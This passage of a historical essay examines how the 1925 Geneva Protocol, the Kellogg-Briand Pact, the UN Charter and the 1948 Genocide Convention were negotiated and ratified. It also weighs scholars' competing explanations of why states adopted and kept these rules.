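Germany, which had lost the war, joined the Protocol almost a year before Britain. The Soviet Union, the country Poland most feared, joined ten months before Poland.

### Why the U.S. Senate did not ratify

The Protocol used nearly the same words as the gas ban that the Senate had approved in 1922. But when the Protocol reached the Senate floor in December 1926, its supporters withdrew it because they expected to lose the vote.

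The opposition was much better organized the second time. General Amos Fries led the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which had been built up for the war and was now fighting for its survival. The chemical industry sided with the Service, as did the American Chemical Society, hundreds of whose members had served in it. The reference publisher EBSCO also lists the American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons among the opponents.

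Surprisingly, some veterans defended gas. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history of the campaign, quotes the American Legion's legislative committee calling gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare" and the most effective at ending a war. The history also describes the other common arguments against a ban, that it would leave the country unprepared and that no treaty could suppress a weapon everyone knew how to make. Opponents of the ban often cited statistics showing that about 25 percent of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with 3 percent of gas casualties. Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania, a former artillery officer, asked whether it would not be more merciful to disable a Central American enemy with gas than to blow him up.

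These arguments existed in 1922 too, but opponents then had only seven weeks between the treaty's signing and the Senate vote, compared with almost eighteen months in 1925–26. The Coolidge administration also failed to get the Army and Navy to speak for the Protocol, although both were inclined to support it. This looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows closing. The memory of the war had not faded much in four years, but this time the opponents had time to organize.

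The Senate returned to the Protocol only after American forces had used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. President Nixon resubmitted it in 1970 but insisted that it covered neither, and the Foreign Relations Committee would not proceed on those terms. In December 1974 the Ford administration kept Nixon's interpretation but renounced, as a matter of policy, the first use of either in war, with exceptions for purposes such as controlling rioting prisoners and rescuing downed aircrews. The Senate then consented unanimously.

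### Horror or an inherited rule

The usual explanation for the Protocol is that people saw what gas did in the First World War and banned it. On the Protocol's centenary, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2025) said in *Secretary-General's message on the Day of Remembrance for all Victims* that countries came together after "witnessing the terrible impact of chemical weapons."

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited military value can explain why governments singled it out, since they tolerated other weapons at least as cruel. He puts more weight on the 1899 declaration, which had marked gas as forbidden before anyone depended on it, and on chance events that helped the prohibition survive.

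Much of the record supports Price. The people with the most experience of gas, including military experts and many veterans, often defended it. Governments that had condemned German gas used it themselves in colonial wars. The wording of the ban passed from Versailles to Washington to Geneva with little change, and a German jurist writing in 1925 traced the Versailles clause back to the Hague declaration. Chance also mattered. Without Harding's advisory committee, the powers might have legalized battlefield gas in 1922, and without Burton's failed export proposal, the 1925 conference would probably have covered only rifles, ships and aircraft.

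An earlier ban does not guarantee a later one, however. The 1899 conference also adopted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but this did not lead to a ban on bombing from the air. At Washington in 1922, a subcommittee concluded that no effective limit on military aircraft was possible, and the full conference postponed the question of how to regulate them. Governments may have treated aircraft differently from gas because they expected to need aircraft, while the military value of gas was still in dispute.

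Public horror also had an effect, mostly on politicians. Root told the Washington conference that armies had used gas "to the horror of all civilization," and France admitted at the League in 1920 that the Council had to say something because the press knew gas was on its agenda. Some of this feeling was dread of the next war. Writers on air power were already describing gas attacks on cities, which would have been far worse than anything at Ypres. Horror made governments feel they had to make a statement about gas, and they could agree on one in a few days, at a conference about something else, because of the older ban.

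### Ethiopia, China and the missing gas war in Europe

Italy used gas in its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935–36. This clearly violated the Protocol, since Italy was a party and Ethiopia had joined within days of the start of the invasion. Japan began using gas in China in 1937. *U.S. Ratification Failure* also counts this as a breach, but Japan had only signed the Protocol and did not ratify it until 1970. Other governments condemned both countries, though their attention soon shifted to the threat of a larger war.

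In Europe, armies that had routinely gassed each other in 1918 did not do so in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation explains this better than moral scruple, which cannot have been Germany's main reason because the Nazi regime murdered millions of people with gas. *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, an encyclopedia article, describes how the Allies began the war with a conditional promise not to use gas and moved in 1942 to open threats of massive retaliation. Armies did use gas between the wars against Ethiopians and Moroccan rebels, partly because neither could retaliate with gas.

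But both sides could also retaliate for most of the First World War, and they used gas anyway. One difference in 1939 was that neither side had started using it. A complete ban is easy for both sides to recognize, whereas they could argue about how much gas a partial limit allowed. The Protocol had put a ban in writing, and the reservations to it had done the same for the threat of retaliation that enforced it. The treaty may therefore have helped deterrence to work, even if no general refrained from using gas out of respect for the law.

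The third explanation is military reluctance, which Jervis emphasizes. The American record gives it some support, since the army acquired no poison gas between 1922 and 1937 even though the Protocol did not bind the United States. But The Trench reports that the share of independent states with an offensive gas program was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War. Many of these programs may have been small or unpopular with the officers who would have had to use the gas. Zanders thinks the Protocol contributed to this by making it harder to justify spending on a weapon that governments had promised not to use first.

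Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason states held back from using gas first, with the Protocol and military distaste for gas making restraint easier. It is hard to be more precise about the importance of each cause, because all three would lead to the same result.

Parties have broken the ban on gas several times since. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, Syria used it against its own population between 2013 and 2018, and Zanders also lists Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He knows of no party that has broken the ban on germ warfare. The Protocol had 147 parties by June 2025, and conventions of 1972 and 1993 now ban possessing biological and chemical weapons.

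### What the gas ban suggests about the general claim

The Protocol was signed less than seven years after the armistice, which fits the idea that lawmaking follows world wars, but the dates when states joined fit it less well. On the U.S. Department of State's list, forty of the parties joined before the Second World War, but only three joined between 1945 and 1959, perhaps because Europe's armies had not used gas in that war. In 1952, a Soviet proposal that the Security Council call on all UN members to ratify got one vote, with ten abstentions. About forty more states joined between 1966 and 1971, while the UN was arguing about American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Many of these states were newly independent, so the war in Vietnam was not the only cause.

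The 1899 declaration was a binding ban made in peacetime, but no army yet relied on gas shells, so most governments were giving up nothing they considered vital. It is therefore a weak counterexample to the claim that binding limits required a war on the scale of the First World War. By 1925 gas had become a serious weapon, and restricting it was much harder. The war also produced the Versailles wording, the League and the surplus weapons that led to the arms-trade conference, so the 1925 Protocol is hard to imagine without it.

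The Protocol's ban on bacteriological weapons is better evidence that states can agree to a ban without a catastrophe. Armies had never fought a germ war on any scale, and the wartime cases were acts of sabotage, most of them secret at the time. Governments banned germ weapons because of what they might become. This was easy, however, because scientists advising the League saw no immediate threat and governments could add germ weapons to the gas ban they were already making.

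The victors led, but inconsistently. An American wrote the text and American pressure got it adopted, but France had blocked the 1922 version, and the United States then did not join the protocol for half a century. Neutral Switzerland and newly independent Poland each changed the result. This is not much like Ikenberry's bargain. It fits Schweller's view better, because a strong state wrote a rule and then declined to be bound by it.

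The great powers in Europe joined anyway, so the treaty did not need the support of the United States, the strongest victor. It also required very little of its parties. None had to pay for inspectors, open a factory to foreigners or punish a violator, and each kept its own gas as insurance. A treaty that required those things would have been much harder to sustain without the United States.

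## How the wartime Allies made the UN Charter

### The League Covenant and the U.S. Senate

The UN Charter was the victors' second attempt at a general treaty to keep the peace. The first was the Covenant of the League of Nations, which the Allies wrote in Paris in 1919 and placed at the front of the Treaty of Versailles. In Article 10, members promised to respect one another's territory and independence and to protect them from outside attack. Article 16 required members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant, but the League's Council could only recommend military action, and most Council decisions had to be unanimous.

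The Covenant delayed war more than it prohibited it. Members could still lawfully fight over some serious disputes after a three-month cooling-off period, as the historian Isabel Hull notes in the London Review of Books' *The Internationalists and Their Plan to Outlaw War*. Official committees in France and Britain had proposed stricter rules in 1917–18, with penalties for any state that refused arbitration or ignored the result. The French plan included an international armed force. President Wilson pushed these plans aside at the Paris conference, according to Jackson, Gorman and colleagues (2019) in *Roundtable XXI-15*.

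The U.S. Senate rejected even the weaker version. Many senators feared that Article 10 would commit American troops to foreign wars without a vote of Congress. Wilson had already offended senators by taking none of them to Paris, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. When the Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, proposed fourteen reservations, Wilson urged Democrats to vote against any version that contained them, as Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* recounts. In November 1919 the version with reservations lost by 39 votes to 55 and the original by 38 to 53, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The following March, a version with reservations received 49 votes to 35, seven short of the two thirds a treaty needs.

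The American officials who planned the UN in the 1940s had watched all this happen. They wanted the strongest states to be members from the start and the organization to be able to order action without every member's consent. To get the Charter through the Senate, they also had to make sure the UN could never order the United States into a war.

### A ban on war in peacetime

Between these two attempts, governments signed a treaty that went further than the Covenant on paper but had no machinery to enforce it. In 1927 the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, proposed that France and the United States renounce war with each other. He wanted to draw the Americans back into European security. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, wanted to avoid that, but the proposal was popular in both countries, so he invited every other state to join. This turned a near-alliance into a general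 statement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact to Outlaw War* describes the result as a product of realpolitik, and notes that Kellogg won a Nobel Peace Prize for the treaty although he had tried to avoid negotiating it.

The Kellogg-Briand Pact has two short operative articles. In the first, the parties condemn war as a way of solving international controversies and "renounce it, as an instrument of national policy." In the second, they promise to settle all disputes peacefully. Before signing, France secured an understanding that wars fought in self-defense or to honor alliances would still be lawful. Britain counted the defense of its whole empire as self-defense, and the United States reserved its claim to police the Western Hemisphere.

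Fifteen states signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris on 27 August 1928, and the U.S. Senate approved it by 85 votes to 1. By 1934 it had 63 parties, which Hull puts at about 85 percent of the world's states. Germany was the first to sign. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men, so a rule against war improved its position relative to better-armed neighbors.

The pact meets the definition of a sweeping treaty, and governments concluded it almost ten years after the armistice, with no new catastrophe to prompt them. It may count against the claim that such treaties need a world war, depending on how long the effects of the First World War lasted. The campaign behind the pact did grow out of that war. The pact also committed governments to very little, with so many exceptions that one senator called it "an international kiss."

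### Which treaty outlawed war

In their 2017 book *The Internationalists*, the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact first outlawed war and that the UN Charter built on it. Before the pact, they say, a state could lawfully go to war to enforce its rights. A conqueror could keep the land it took, a treaty imposed by force was valid, and neutral states could not impose sanctions on an aggressor because they had to treat both sides alike.

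The pact undermined all of these rules. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Secretary of State Henry Stimson cited the pact when he refused to recognize the conquest, and the League's members soon did the same. In 1941 the U.S. attorney general used the pact to justify arming Britain while the United States was neutral. Prosecutors at Nuremberg cited the pact against Germany's leaders.

Hathaway and Shapiro also compiled more than 800 transfers of territory between 1816 and 2014. In their reply to critics in Jackson and colleagues, they report 1.21 conquests a year before the pact and 0.26 a year after 1948. The area conquered fell from about 295,000 square kilometers a year to about 15,000. From 1929 to 1948, conquest declined only slightly, but other governments treated most of the new conquests as illegal, and nearly all were reversed after the Second World War. They argue that conquest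 declined because unrecognized conquests are worth less, since a state has less reason to seize resources it cannot easily sell.

The historian Stephen Wertheim replies that the pact renounced every kind of war, so judging it by conquest alone makes it look more successful than it was. He also thinks the law changed much more between 1914 and 1919, when the Allies created the League, than in the five years before or after 1928. John Mueller, a political scientist, argues that the First World War had already made war unacceptable to most people in Europe and America, and that the world would have turned out about the same without the pact. Hull treats the pact as one step in a process that included the settlement of 1815 and nineteenth-century arbitration treaties.

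Other critics question the wording and the data. In *Letters From the January 7, 2019, Issue* (Rosenthal and Wertheim, 2019), Michael Rosenthal argues that the parties renounced war voluntarily but did not make it illegal. Pezeshk, writing about the response to the book, reports that a researcher named Altman doubts that conquest has declined as much as the figures suggest.

Hathaway and Shapiro deny claiming that the world would still be full of conquest without the pact. They think governments would probably have restricted war in some other way if the pact had failed. But they argue that the pact could still have been a cause, just as two fires can each help to burn down a house even if either would have been enough. They also accept the historian Daniel Gorman's objection that the pact could not have ended aggressive war without the Second World War.

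Stimson's note is good evidence that the pact changed how governments argued about conquest, but it did not get Japan out of Manchuria. Conquest declined only after 1945, when nuclear weapons, American alliances and the UN had also appeared, so these figures do not show how much the pact contributed. Even the pact's strongest defenders believe it took a second world war to make the rule effective. The pact is therefore evidence that states can adopt a sweeping rule in peacetime, but not that they can make it work.

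### Planning the Charter during the war

American planning for a new order began soon after war broke out in Europe in September 1939, more than two years before the United States entered the war. That autumn the State Department assigned the economist Leo Pasvolsky to study postwar problems. Wertheim reports that by May 1940 another planner, the geographer Isaiah Bowman, had concluded that "only force will make and keep a good peace." Hathaway and Shapiro trace the Charter directly to the work of a State Department group that began in 1941.

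James Shotwell, a Columbia University historian who had helped inspire the 1928 pact, wrote an early draft for this group in July 1942. Hathaway and Shapiro see his role as a direct link between the pact and the Charter. Wertheim answers them well by pointing out that Shotwell had always wanted a ban on war to be backed by force, and that his 1942 draft provided for a directorate of great powers with no general assembly. Wertheim finds that the American planners borrowed more from the League, the British Empire and the Allied wartime councils than from the pact.

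In the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, Roosevelt and Churchill said that all nations must abandon the use of force and that aggressors should be disarmed until there was a "permanent system of general security." Churchill's draft had referred more explicitly to an international organization, but Roosevelt removed the reference because he feared a reaction at home. In January 1942 twenty-six governments endorsed the Charter's principles in the Declaration by United Nations, and promised to devote their full resources to the war and not to make a separate peace. The peace organization later took its name from this military alliance. In October 1943, at a conference in Moscow, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed to create a general organization open to all "peace-loving" states.

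The four powers worked out most of the design at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, between August and October 1944. In its short history of the Charter, the United Nations (2015) calls these talks the decisive step. The delegations agreed on an assembly that would discuss and recommend, a security council with the main responsibility for peace, a court and a secretariat. They also agreed that members would make armed forces available to the council.

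The Allies could not agree on how the Security Council should vote. The Soviet Union wanted each great power to have a veto over all substantive matters, including its own disputes. The Americans and British thought that a party to a dispute should not vote on it. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that a great power would have to abstain when the council was recommending a peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it was a party, but could veto any enforcement, even against itself. No great power could veto a procedural decision.

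Roosevelt had personal reasons for wanting all this settled before the fighting stopped. He had served under Wilson, and in 1920 he ran for vice president on a ticket that supported the League and lost badly. He expected Americans to lose interest in foreign commitments once their soldiers came home. Hathaway and Shapiro write that the United States also pressed the Soviet Union to agree before the unity created by the war collapsed. While the war continued, each of the main Allies needed the others. Roosevelt also kept the organization separate from the peace terms, so that a quarrel over borders or reparations could not block it as the Versailles treaty had blocked American membership of the League.

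Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and the San Francisco conference opened on schedule thirteen days later. Japan was still fighting when the conference ended. The Allies wrote the Charter in the last years of the war, while their losses were rising and before their victory was complete. In Ikenberry's theory, by contrast, the leading state makes its choice after it has won.

### What the smaller states won and were refused

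Delegates from fifty countries came to San Francisco, but their agenda was the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, and the great powers had already agreed on the parts they cared about most. The smaller states could improve almost any other part of the text.

Smaller states helped shape the Charter's central rule, the ban on force. The Dumbarton Oaks draft required members to refrain from force "in any manner inconsistent with the purposes of the Organization." Australia and other smaller states wanted an explicit guarantee for their borders, so the San Francisco conference added the words "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state." Some lawyers have since argued that these words permit force that takes no territory and overthrows no government, although the states that asked for them wanted to strengthen the ban.

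Latin American governments had agreed in March 1945 to help one another against attack, and they worried that under the draft Charter the Security Council, and therefore any great power with a veto, could stop them. Article 51, which protects individual and collective self-defense, was largely a response to this concern. Smaller states also won a broad right for the General Assembly to discuss anything within the Charter's scope, a higher status for the Economic and Social Council, and a declaration on the interests of people living in colonies. The colonial powers accepted a duty to develop "self-government" in most of these territories, but kept the word "independence" out of it.

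The smaller states failed to limit the veto. Australia proposed removing it from decisions about peaceful settlement but keeping it for enforcement. The great powers refused even this, and made it clear that there would be no organization without the Yalta formula. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the other delegates to show them what rejecting the veto would do. Ten states voted for the Australian amendment, twenty voted against it, and fifteen abstained. The conference also declined to give the International Court of Justice automatic jurisdiction over disputes, which the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed.

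To console smaller states, the great powers promised them a chance to renegotiate the Charter. Article 109 required the Assembly to consider a review conference at its tenth annual session, and allowed it to call one by a simple majority with the votes of any seven members of the Security Council. A great power could therefore not veto the conference itself, only the changes it recommended. The Assembly took up the question in 1955, but no review conference has met.

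### The main articles and the veto

Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state. This is broader than the 1928 pact, which referred only to "war" and so left governments room to call an invasion an incident or a police action. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, an article in the Houston Law Review, quotes the view that the Charter contained the first general ban on *force*, and identifies self-defense and action authorized by the Security Council as two exceptions to it.

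Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, and others may help it, "if an armed attack occurs" and until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. They must report their actions to the Council immediately. Under Chapter VII, the Council can identify a threat to the peace, order economic sanctions and, if those are inadequate, use armed force.

Article 25 makes the Security Council's decisions binding on every member, including members that voted against them or had no seat. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. Together these articles give the Council a power unlike any the League's Council had. If the Security Council orders an embargo, a member cannot excuse itself by citing a trade agreement with the target.

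The great powers would not have accepted this authority without Article 27, which sets the Council's voting rules. The permanent members are China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), Britain and the United States. The Council originally had eleven members and needed seven votes to make a decision, and since 1965 it has had fifteen members and needed nine.

| Decision | Votes needed | Can a permanent member veto it? | Must a party to the dispute abstain? |
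|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Any nine | No | No |
| Recommending a peaceful settlement | Nine, with no veto | Yes, unless it is a party | Yes |
| Sanctions or force | Nine, with no veto | Yes, even if it is a party | No |

If a permanent member invades its neighbor, the Council may recommend negotiations, and on paper the invader has to abstain from that vote. But if the Council tries to identify an act of aggression and order sanctions, the invader may vote, and its vote against the resolution defeats it even if the other fourteen members are in favor. The invasion is still illegal under Article 2(4), and the victim may still fight back under Article 51, with help from other states, but the Council cannot order any state to respond. A permanent member can block action against an ally in the same way.

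Each permanent member can also block any amendment that would remove its veto. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of UN members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council." The amendments listed in a UN note to the Charter text enlarged the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and adjusted the procedure for calling a review conference, but left the veto in place. A permanent member can veto its own expulsion too, because a persistent violator of the Charter can be expelled only if the Council recommends it.

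Smaller states have a collective veto. Seven of the ten elected members can defeat any resolution by withholding their votes, because that leaves only eight of the nine votes required. The Council has also, in practice, allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains, although Article 27 requires that member's "concurring" vote. Neither the collective veto nor the practice on abstentions helps a state that a permanent member has attacked.

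The veto met a Soviet demand, but it also solved the problem Wilson had faced in the Senate, which had rejected a treaty that seemed to let foreigners send Americans to war. Under the Charter, the Security Council could not decide to use force if the United States voted against it.

### From signature to entry into force

Delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945. Roosevelt had included leading senators from both parties in the US delegation, and on 28 July the US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. The Charter could enter into force once all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it, which they did by 24 October, within four months of the signing.

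The first test of a nuclear weapon took place on 16 July, between the signing and the Senate vote. Most of the people who wrote the Charter did not know such a weapon was coming, and the text contains nothing about it. Within a year the great powers were arguing over whether the veto should apply to the control of atomic energy.

### How much the text owed to the war

The UN Charter is the best example for the claim that sweeping treaties need a world war and a victor-led order. The war put a new international organization on the agenda and gave governments a reason to finish quickly, and a coalition already fighting together supplied its original members. Under Article 3, a state could be an original member only if it had taken part in the San Francisco conference or signed the 1942 Declaration by United Nations. Several neutral countries, including Turkey, declared war on Germany or Japan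 early in 1945 to secure an invitation to the conference.

Allied power is most visible in the provisions that treat some states differently from others. The Charter names five Allies as permanent members of the Security Council. Articles 53 and 107 exempted certain measures against wartime enemies from the Charter's restrictions, which fits Lascurettes's view that dominant states aim their rules at a rival. The veto fits Schweller's argument that an institution cannot bind the states that control it. Ikenberry's theory explains why the United States wanted a lasting organization, but the United States could block enforcement of the limits it accepted in the Charter.

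The earlier drafts had more influence on the structure. The League already had a council with permanent seats for great powers, an assembly, a secretariat and an associated court. Under Article 92 of the Charter, the new court's statute is based on the old one's. The planners mostly kept this structure and changed the voting, the enforcement powers and the membership. Kingdon's idea of a policy window would predict this, since a workable draft was available when the politics changed.

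But these drafts were also products of war. Jackson and colleagues describe a movement for peace through law that had been active in France since the nineteenth century but had little influence on policy before 1914. The destruction of the First World War made people listen to the movement, but it still had no sympathetic government until 1924. The idea of compulsory arbitration, several treaties that used it, and the 1928 ban all came about in peacetime, whereas both organizations with authority to act against an aggressor came out of world wars.

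Most governments had already signed a treaty against aggressive war before the Second World War, but they may well have needed that war to create a council that could give binding orders. Even then, the strongest states agreed only because the council could never direct those orders at them.

### The ban on force in 2025 and 2026

The Charter's text on the use of force has not changed since 1945, but respect for the rule has held up much less well. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026), complete to 30 April 2026, records no Charter amendment adopted after 1971.

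For decades the Charter's ban on the use of force had a respectable record. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, point out that the great powers have not fought a direct war since 1945 and that no UN member has disappeared through conquest. They concede that nuclear weapons and trade are partly responsible. Governments that broke the rule usually claimed self-defense, which suggests that they thought it mattered, although weak excuses also weaken a rule. Powerful states got away with more. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 without the Security Council's permission, and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 clearly violated the Charter.

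By August 2025, Hathaway and Patrick thought three of the five permanent members seemed willing to abandon the ban. Russia was trying to keep the territory it had taken from Ukraine. China had built bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea and ignored an arbitration ruling against it. President Trump had refused to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force.

Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, treat the American threats as especially dangerous because the rule has always depended on expectations, an argument Vandenbroeck reproduces in *Might Unmake Right*. A government tempted to invade its neighbor could be deterred without believing in the Charter, as long as it expected sanctions, or possibly an American-led army like the one that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991. If the United States stops responding, or makes similar threats itself, that expectation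 disappears. Hathaway and Shapiro also think that imposing tariffs on friendly countries weakens sanctions, because economic penalties lose their meaning when they no longer follow a violation.

Mueller had already rejected the premise in 2019. He thinks people turned against war between developed states for reasons that had little to do with the United States, and that American interventions have damaged the rule more than they have upheld it. Schweller proposes testing whether violations increase as the leading state declines, which may help settle this disagreement over the coming years.

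Hathaway and Shapiro hope that other governments will take over. In 2022, 143 states, including the United States, voted in the General Assembly to condemn Russia's attempted annexation of Ukrainian territory. The Assembly can only make recommendations, so states have to impose any penalties themselves. Hathaway and Patrick suggest a coalition of "Friends of the Charter," built around middle powers that have little to gain from a return to conquest. They think the most likely outcome is a mixture of regional organizations, great-power spheres of influence and coalitions formed for particular problems, which would be more flexible and more violent than the present order.

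## How the Genocide Convention was drafted

### Lemkin's proposals of 1933 and 1944

In 1933, six years before the Second World War began, Raphael Lemkin, a deputy prosecutor in Warsaw, proposed two new international crimes to protect human groups from destruction. *Acts Constituting a General (Transnational) Danger*, his paper for a conference of criminal lawyers in Madrid, defined "barbarity" as attacking people's lives, liberty, dignity or livelihoods out of hatred for their racial, religious or social group, or in order to exterminate it. "Vandalism" meant destroying the group's cultural or artistic works for the same reasons. Lemkin wanted every state to be able to try these crimes, wherever they took place, as states already could with piracy.

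The conference adopted neither proposal. The historian Piotr Madajczyk writes that the Polish authorities took Lemkin off the country's delegation at the last moment, but that he still put his ideas before the participants. Madajczyk also places Lemkin in a circle of like-minded lawyers that included Vespasian Pella of Romania, who later helped him with the UN's first draft.

Lemkin first used the word "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, a book on German occupation law that came out in late 1944. By then he was living in the United States.

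### What the Nuremberg judgment left out

In 1945–46 the four main Allies tried Germany's surviving leaders at Nuremberg for waging aggressive war, war crimes and "crimes against humanity," which covered the murder, enslavement, deportation and persecution of civilians. The tribunal could punish crimes against humanity only if they were connected to the war or to war crimes. The judges described Germany's race laws of 1935 but did not accept that the persecution of Jews had been part of preparing for war, so in effect they limited the crime to acts committed after September 1939.

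The Allies had chosen this limit deliberately. In *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention* (2022), the legal scholar William Schabas quotes Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, explaining it to the conference that wrote the tribunal's charter. Jackson said that a government's treatment of its own citizens did not ordinarily justify outside interference. He added that at times in his own country "minorities are unfairly treated," perhaps referring to racial segregation.

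Another prosecutor, Henry King, met Lemkin in a Nuremberg hotel just after the judgment and remembered him as unshaven, dressed in ragged clothes, and furious that the tribunal had ignored "peacetime genocide." King told this story some sixty years later, but what Lemkin did next supports it.

### The 1946 resolution

Lemkin hurried to New York, where the UN General Assembly was meeting, and persuaded Cuba, India and Panama to sponsor a resolution he had drafted. On 22 November 1946 the Cuban delegate, Ernesto Dihigo, told the Assembly's legal committee that some acts of genocide had escaped punishment at Nuremberg because they were committed before the war. He wanted the Assembly to declare genocide an international crime, so that nobody could argue in future that no law had prohibited it.

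On 11 December 1946 the Assembly unanimously declared genocide a crime under international law, without debate, and ordered work on a convention. Minutes later it approved an American resolution affirming the legal principles of the Nuremberg tribunal. The aims of the two resolutions conflicted, since Cuba and its partners wanted to escape Nuremberg law's restriction to crimes connected with war. Neither resolution obliged a government to do anything, which made it easy to vote for both. The genocide resolution also left out the sponsors' two main demands, that the crime should cover peacetime and that any state should be able to prosecute it.

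### The drafts of 1947 and 1948

The UN Secretariat produced the first draft in June 1947 with three outside experts: Lemkin, Pella and Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, the French judge at Nuremberg. The draft covered physical, biological and cultural genocide, roughly meaning killing a group's members, preventing births among them, and destroying their language, religion or culture. Donnedieu de Vabres called it a "maximum programme" from which governments could choose.

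France wanted something much narrower. In May 1947 it had proposed limiting the crime to extermination by killing, in peace or war. That October it warned that a ban on cultural genocide would invite political interference in countries' domestic affairs. Britain doubted that a separate convention was needed. It proposed giving the subject to the International Law Commission, a new body of legal experts that would write down the Nuremberg principles but had no members yet. Norway objected that Nuremberg had dealt only with war, while genocide was "a problem of peace as well as of war." In November 1947 the Assembly asked the UN's Economic and Social Council to finish the convention without waiting for every government's comments.

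The Council gave the job to a committee of China, France, Lebanon, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United States and Venezuela, which met in April and May 1948. France and the Soviet Union wanted the text to call genocide a crime against humanity. Other members refused because the phrase now had a technical meaning that included a link to war. The committee instead called genocide a "crime against mankind" in the preamble and wrote in the first article that it was a crime in peace as well as in war.

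The Assembly's legal committee, where every UN member had a vote, took up this draft in Paris that autumn. Some governments still hoped to avoid a treaty. According to the UN record of an early meeting, Mexico's delegate suggested that the committee first vote on whether to write a convention or merely a declaration.

### What the delegates removed

The legal committee first voted to protect political groups, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions, according to *The United Nations Report of the New Zealand Delegation* (1949). The Eastern European states and some Latin American ones objected that political groups were less stable and homogeneous than national or religious ones, and that protecting them would make it harder for governments to act against subversive movements. The Soviet Union was among the opponents, and the United Nations record shows that Uruguay was too.

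The United States, until then the main supporter of including political groups, asked the committee to take them out because many states would otherwise reject the convention. The committee voted again and excluded them by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. The American delegate, Ernest Gross, later said that he had agreed to the change to get unanimous approval. In the United Nations record he sounds annoyed that the Soviet Union had then abstained. Because political groups were left out, a government that tried to kill every member of an opposition party would not be committing genocide under the convention unless it was also trying to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

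The Soviet Union and Poland had pressed for a ban on cultural genocide. According to the United Nations commentary on the draft, the seven-state committee gave it a separate article because one general definition would not fit both cultural and other forms of genocide. Pakistan also wanted a ban, and its *Amendment to article III of the draft Convention* (United Nations, 1948) proposed covering forced conversions and the destruction of places of worship. Opponents thought the treatment of minorities belonged in human rights agreements. The legal committee dropped cultural genocide by 25 votes to 16, with 4 abstentions, but later made an exception by banning the taking of children from one group to give to another.

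Delegates also rejected, by a large margin, a proposal to cover measures that drive people from their homes through fear of further mistreatment. Judges have since cited this vote as a reason to exclude "ethnic cleansing" from the definition of genocide, according to Schabas's introductory note to the convention for the UN.

The Soviet Union and others argued that trial by an international court would violate national sovereignty. New Zealand replied that governments were usually involved in genocide, so leaving trials to their own courts would make the convention useless. Under the compromise in Article VI, a suspect can stand trial in the country where the crime took place, or before an international criminal court whose authority the states concerned have accepted. No such court existed, and the Assembly asked the International Law Commission to study the idea. In 1933 Lemkin had wanted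 other countries' courts to be able to try suspects, but the Assembly did not give them that power.

The legal committee approved the convention by 30 votes to none with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 9 December 1948 with all 56 participating states in favor. The Soviet delegate objected to the lack of a ban on cultural genocide and to the role of the International Court of Justice. He could still vote for the convention because the vote did not bind his country.

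### The definition and the duties

Article II defines genocide as any of five acts committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part," a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such." The acts are:

- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group
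- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group

A prosecutor has to prove both an act on this list and the intent. An army that kills thousands of villagers from a minority commits genocide if it means to destroy the minority, in whole or in part, but a different crime if it kills them only to frighten the rest into leaving.

Article I obliges parties to prevent and punish genocide "in time of peace or in time of war." Other articles require them to pass the necessary laws, to punish conspiracy, attempts, complicity and direct public incitement, and to deny immunity to heads of state. Article IX lets the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, decide cases about the convention, including whether a state is itself responsible for genocide. One party can bring such a case without the other's agreement.

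In *Genocide in International Law*, Schabas attributes the narrow definition to the unusually heavy duties that states were taking on. The historian Dirk Moses argues instead that states shaped the idea of genocide in their own interests, and that it is "no accident" that the crime is so hard to prove. Both can be right, because governments that feared a duty to intervene abroad and governments that feared charges at home would both have wanted a narrow definition. The reasons delegates gave for excluding political groups and cultural genocide are closer to Moses's view, since they were mostly about keeping control at home.

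### Reservations and American ratification

The convention entered into force on 12 January 1951, but by then some governments were objecting to the Soviet bloc's reservations, particularly the bloc's refusal to let the Court hear disputes without its consent. Under UN practice, a state could not join with a reservation if an existing party objected. That May, the Court said in an advisory opinion that because the convention did not mention reservations, a state could join with one even if some parties objected, provided it was compatible with the treaty's "object and purpose." This helped the convention gain members but let them avoid some of its obligations. Most of the reservations since then have concerned Article IX.

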